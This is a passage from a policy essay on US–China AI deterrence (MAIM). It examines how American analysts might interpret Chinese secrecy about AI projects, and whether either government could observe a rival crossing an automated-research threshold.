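A Chinese threshold would probably apply to China as well, or Washington would demand that it did. American analysts would then have to judge whether Chinese projects were complying, often with little information from the projects. How much this lack of information alarmed the analysts would depend on what they assumed about secrecy.

Suppose US officials are watching 100 Chinese AI projects, of which 20 are dangerous. The teams behind 18 of those 20 (90 per cent) say nothing about their work. The table shows how likely a silent project is to be dangerous, depending on how many of the 80 harmless ones are also silent. All the figures are illustrative.

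| Share of harmless projects that stay silent | Silent and harmless | Silent and dangerous | Chance that a silent project is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 18 | 53% |
| 50% | 40 | 18 | 31% |
| 90% | 72 | 18 | 20% |

Every row has the same number of dangerous projects. In the last row, the analysts learn nothing from silence, because they already knew that 20 per cent of the projects were dangerous.

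An analyst used to American companies that advertise their models might assume that harmless projects have no reason to hide, and so rely on the first row. If the last row were correct instead, a government that made this mistake and sabotaged every project it thought more likely than not to be dangerous would attack all 90 silent projects, including 72 harmless ones.

How Washington should read Chinese silence about an AI project probably depends on the type of project. The Chinese case for hiding weakness gives a military laboratory reason to stay silent even about harmless work. Many of China's commercial laboratories release their models for anyone to download, so it would mean more if one of them suddenly stopped publishing. Rendall and colleagues find that AI development is not yet as secretive as the nuclear arms race was. During a crisis, Chinese officials may be silent only because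 they are waiting for their leaders to agree on an answer.

Hendrycks and Khoja, who support MAIM, make a stronger inference. They argue that if a rival protects its project against sabotage, rejects demands for transparency and carries on despite limited attacks, other states will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. This behaviour is more evidence than silence alone, but a government might do the same if it thought the demands for transparency were preparation for a strike. Threats of sabotage also give harmless projects a reason to hide. As more of them hide, the true figures move towards those in the last row, and silence becomes less informative just as officials are paying more attention to it.

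### How American analysts judge Chinese AI

American analysts may also start with a higher estimate of the danger. Remler's *Red Lines* (June 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examines the AI systems of seven leading Chinese developers. Remler uses "capability thresholds" to ask whether these systems can already do things that endanger the United States, and the red lines of the title are not warnings to China.

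He argues that analysts should measure this in absolute terms, not by how far China lags behind. He thinks policy based on rankings leads to complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks. This is sound advice for judging a hacking tool, which can do damage even if a better one exists. But it could make a Chinese threshold harder to understand. If a Chinese official expressed fear of falling further behind, an analyst who had learned to ignore the gap between the two countries might dismiss that fear as a pretext.

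Remler also thinks that in China "any company can function as an instrument of state power". He cites a 2017 law that requires organisations and citizens to help the intelligence services, though he accepts that practical difficulties slow the army's use of civilian technology. On this view, silence from a commercial laboratory is about as worrying as silence from a military one. If an analyst thinks that half of all Chinese projects are dangerous, instead of a fifth, the chance that a silent project is dangerous rises from 53 to 82 per cent, using the other figures from the first row of the table. Even with the figures from the last row, it is 50 per cent.

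Of Remler's judgements, the one about Chinese safety policy could most directly affect how Washington reads a threshold. He writes that Chinese AI governance is "not about safety in the Western sense" and serves political control. His evidence includes the 2025 safety framework, which lists "challenges to existing social order" among its risks. But the same framework also warns of a sudden leap in machine intelligence, according to The Straits Times. In its May 2026 rules for AI agents, China also tells developers to improve their ability to detect and block improper behaviour. China's government apparently wants to keep AI from criticising the Party and from escaping control. An American who had noticed only the first aim would probably dismiss a Chinese warning about AI escaping control.

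Remler is one analyst, and his report doesn't show what American officials believe. According to his report, the Department of Commerce had published only three assessments of Chinese models by June 2026, all of them weeks or months late. He recommends publishing an assessment within 72 hours of each new model's release. Faster testing would replace some guesswork with evidence, but only about models that Chinese companies had released, and a forbidden project would probably not release its models.

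### Could anyone see a threshold being crossed?

Critics of MAIM doubt that either government could tell when the other had crossed a line. Jason Ross Arnold identifies four difficulties in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025):

- Chips, computing power and data centres are imperfect signs of progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that had cost much less than American ones.
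- A breakthrough could come faster than analysts could confirm it.
- The work may be spread over many laboratories and sites.
- Spying to monitor a rival is hard to distinguish from spying to steal its secrets, so it may cause a crisis of its own.

In Arnold's example of a false alarm, the American government sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is racing ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud service. The opposite mistake would be to miss a powerful new kind of model. Arnold adds that a country afraid of sabotage has good reason to spread false information that makes its progress look slower.

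Abecassis, in his essay for MIRI, thinks the threshold is unclear. AI takes over research gradually, so there may be no single day on which the work becomes fully automated. A model built for ordinary programming may also be good at AI research, and developers can't predict exactly what a new model will be able to do. He also finds MAIM's argument circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make a rival accept inspections, but a government can't credibly threaten to punish a violation that it could detect only through those inspections.

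If China declared the threshold, Beijing would have to watch American projects. Arnold thinks it would have the easier task, because American society is more open and security at American laboratories is poor. But Delaney points out that the United States could expand its computing power little by little, so that Beijing never saw a clear moment to act. If Beijing mistook a harmless project for one that crossed the threshold, officials in Washington would know that the project was harmless, and might conclude that the Chinese were using it as an excuse.

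Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would be dangerous in a race to superintelligence even if nobody adopted MAIM, because governments that couldn't see a rival's progress would be tempted to strike early. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect an intelligence recursion to take months or years, which would give rivals time to notice it. They think a vague threat can still deter, and Delaney gives an example. Russia doesn't know exactly what its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot one down, but the uncertainty probably makes it more careful.

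This reply is convincing about the race as a whole, since abandoning MAIM would not help either government see better, but it is less convincing about declared thresholds. A government that has promised to respond to a violation will find it harder to ignore a doubtful report, because doing nothing could make its next warning less credible. The comparison with aircraft is also limited, because radar can at least show both sides where the aircraft is. AI, as Rendall and colleagues wrote in 2026, "escapes easy counting", and assessments of what it can do are often wrong. The two governments could look at the same project and reach different conclusions about the balance of power.

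A sceptic could argue that the vocabulary hardly matters. Even if Washington and Beijing agreed on the same definition of automated research in both languages, a satellite picture of a data centre wouldn't show whether people or machines were directing the work inside. Better definitions would help inspectors know what to look for, but inspections would still be necessary.

The objection is strong, but words would still affect how a government responded to a doubtful sighting. Given the same information about a project, a government that took silence as proof of guilt might order sabotage, while one that knew other reasons for silence might ask about the project first.

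Abecassis proposes drawing the line earlier, at things outsiders can see more easily, such as advanced chip factories or very large concentrations of computing power. This would make violations easier to detect, but the United States has more computing power than China, so a Chinese threshold for the largest data centres would restrict American companies first. Washington would probably see the threshold as China's attempt to make the leading country stop so that it could catch up, and it could be right even if Beijing was also sincerely worried about safety.
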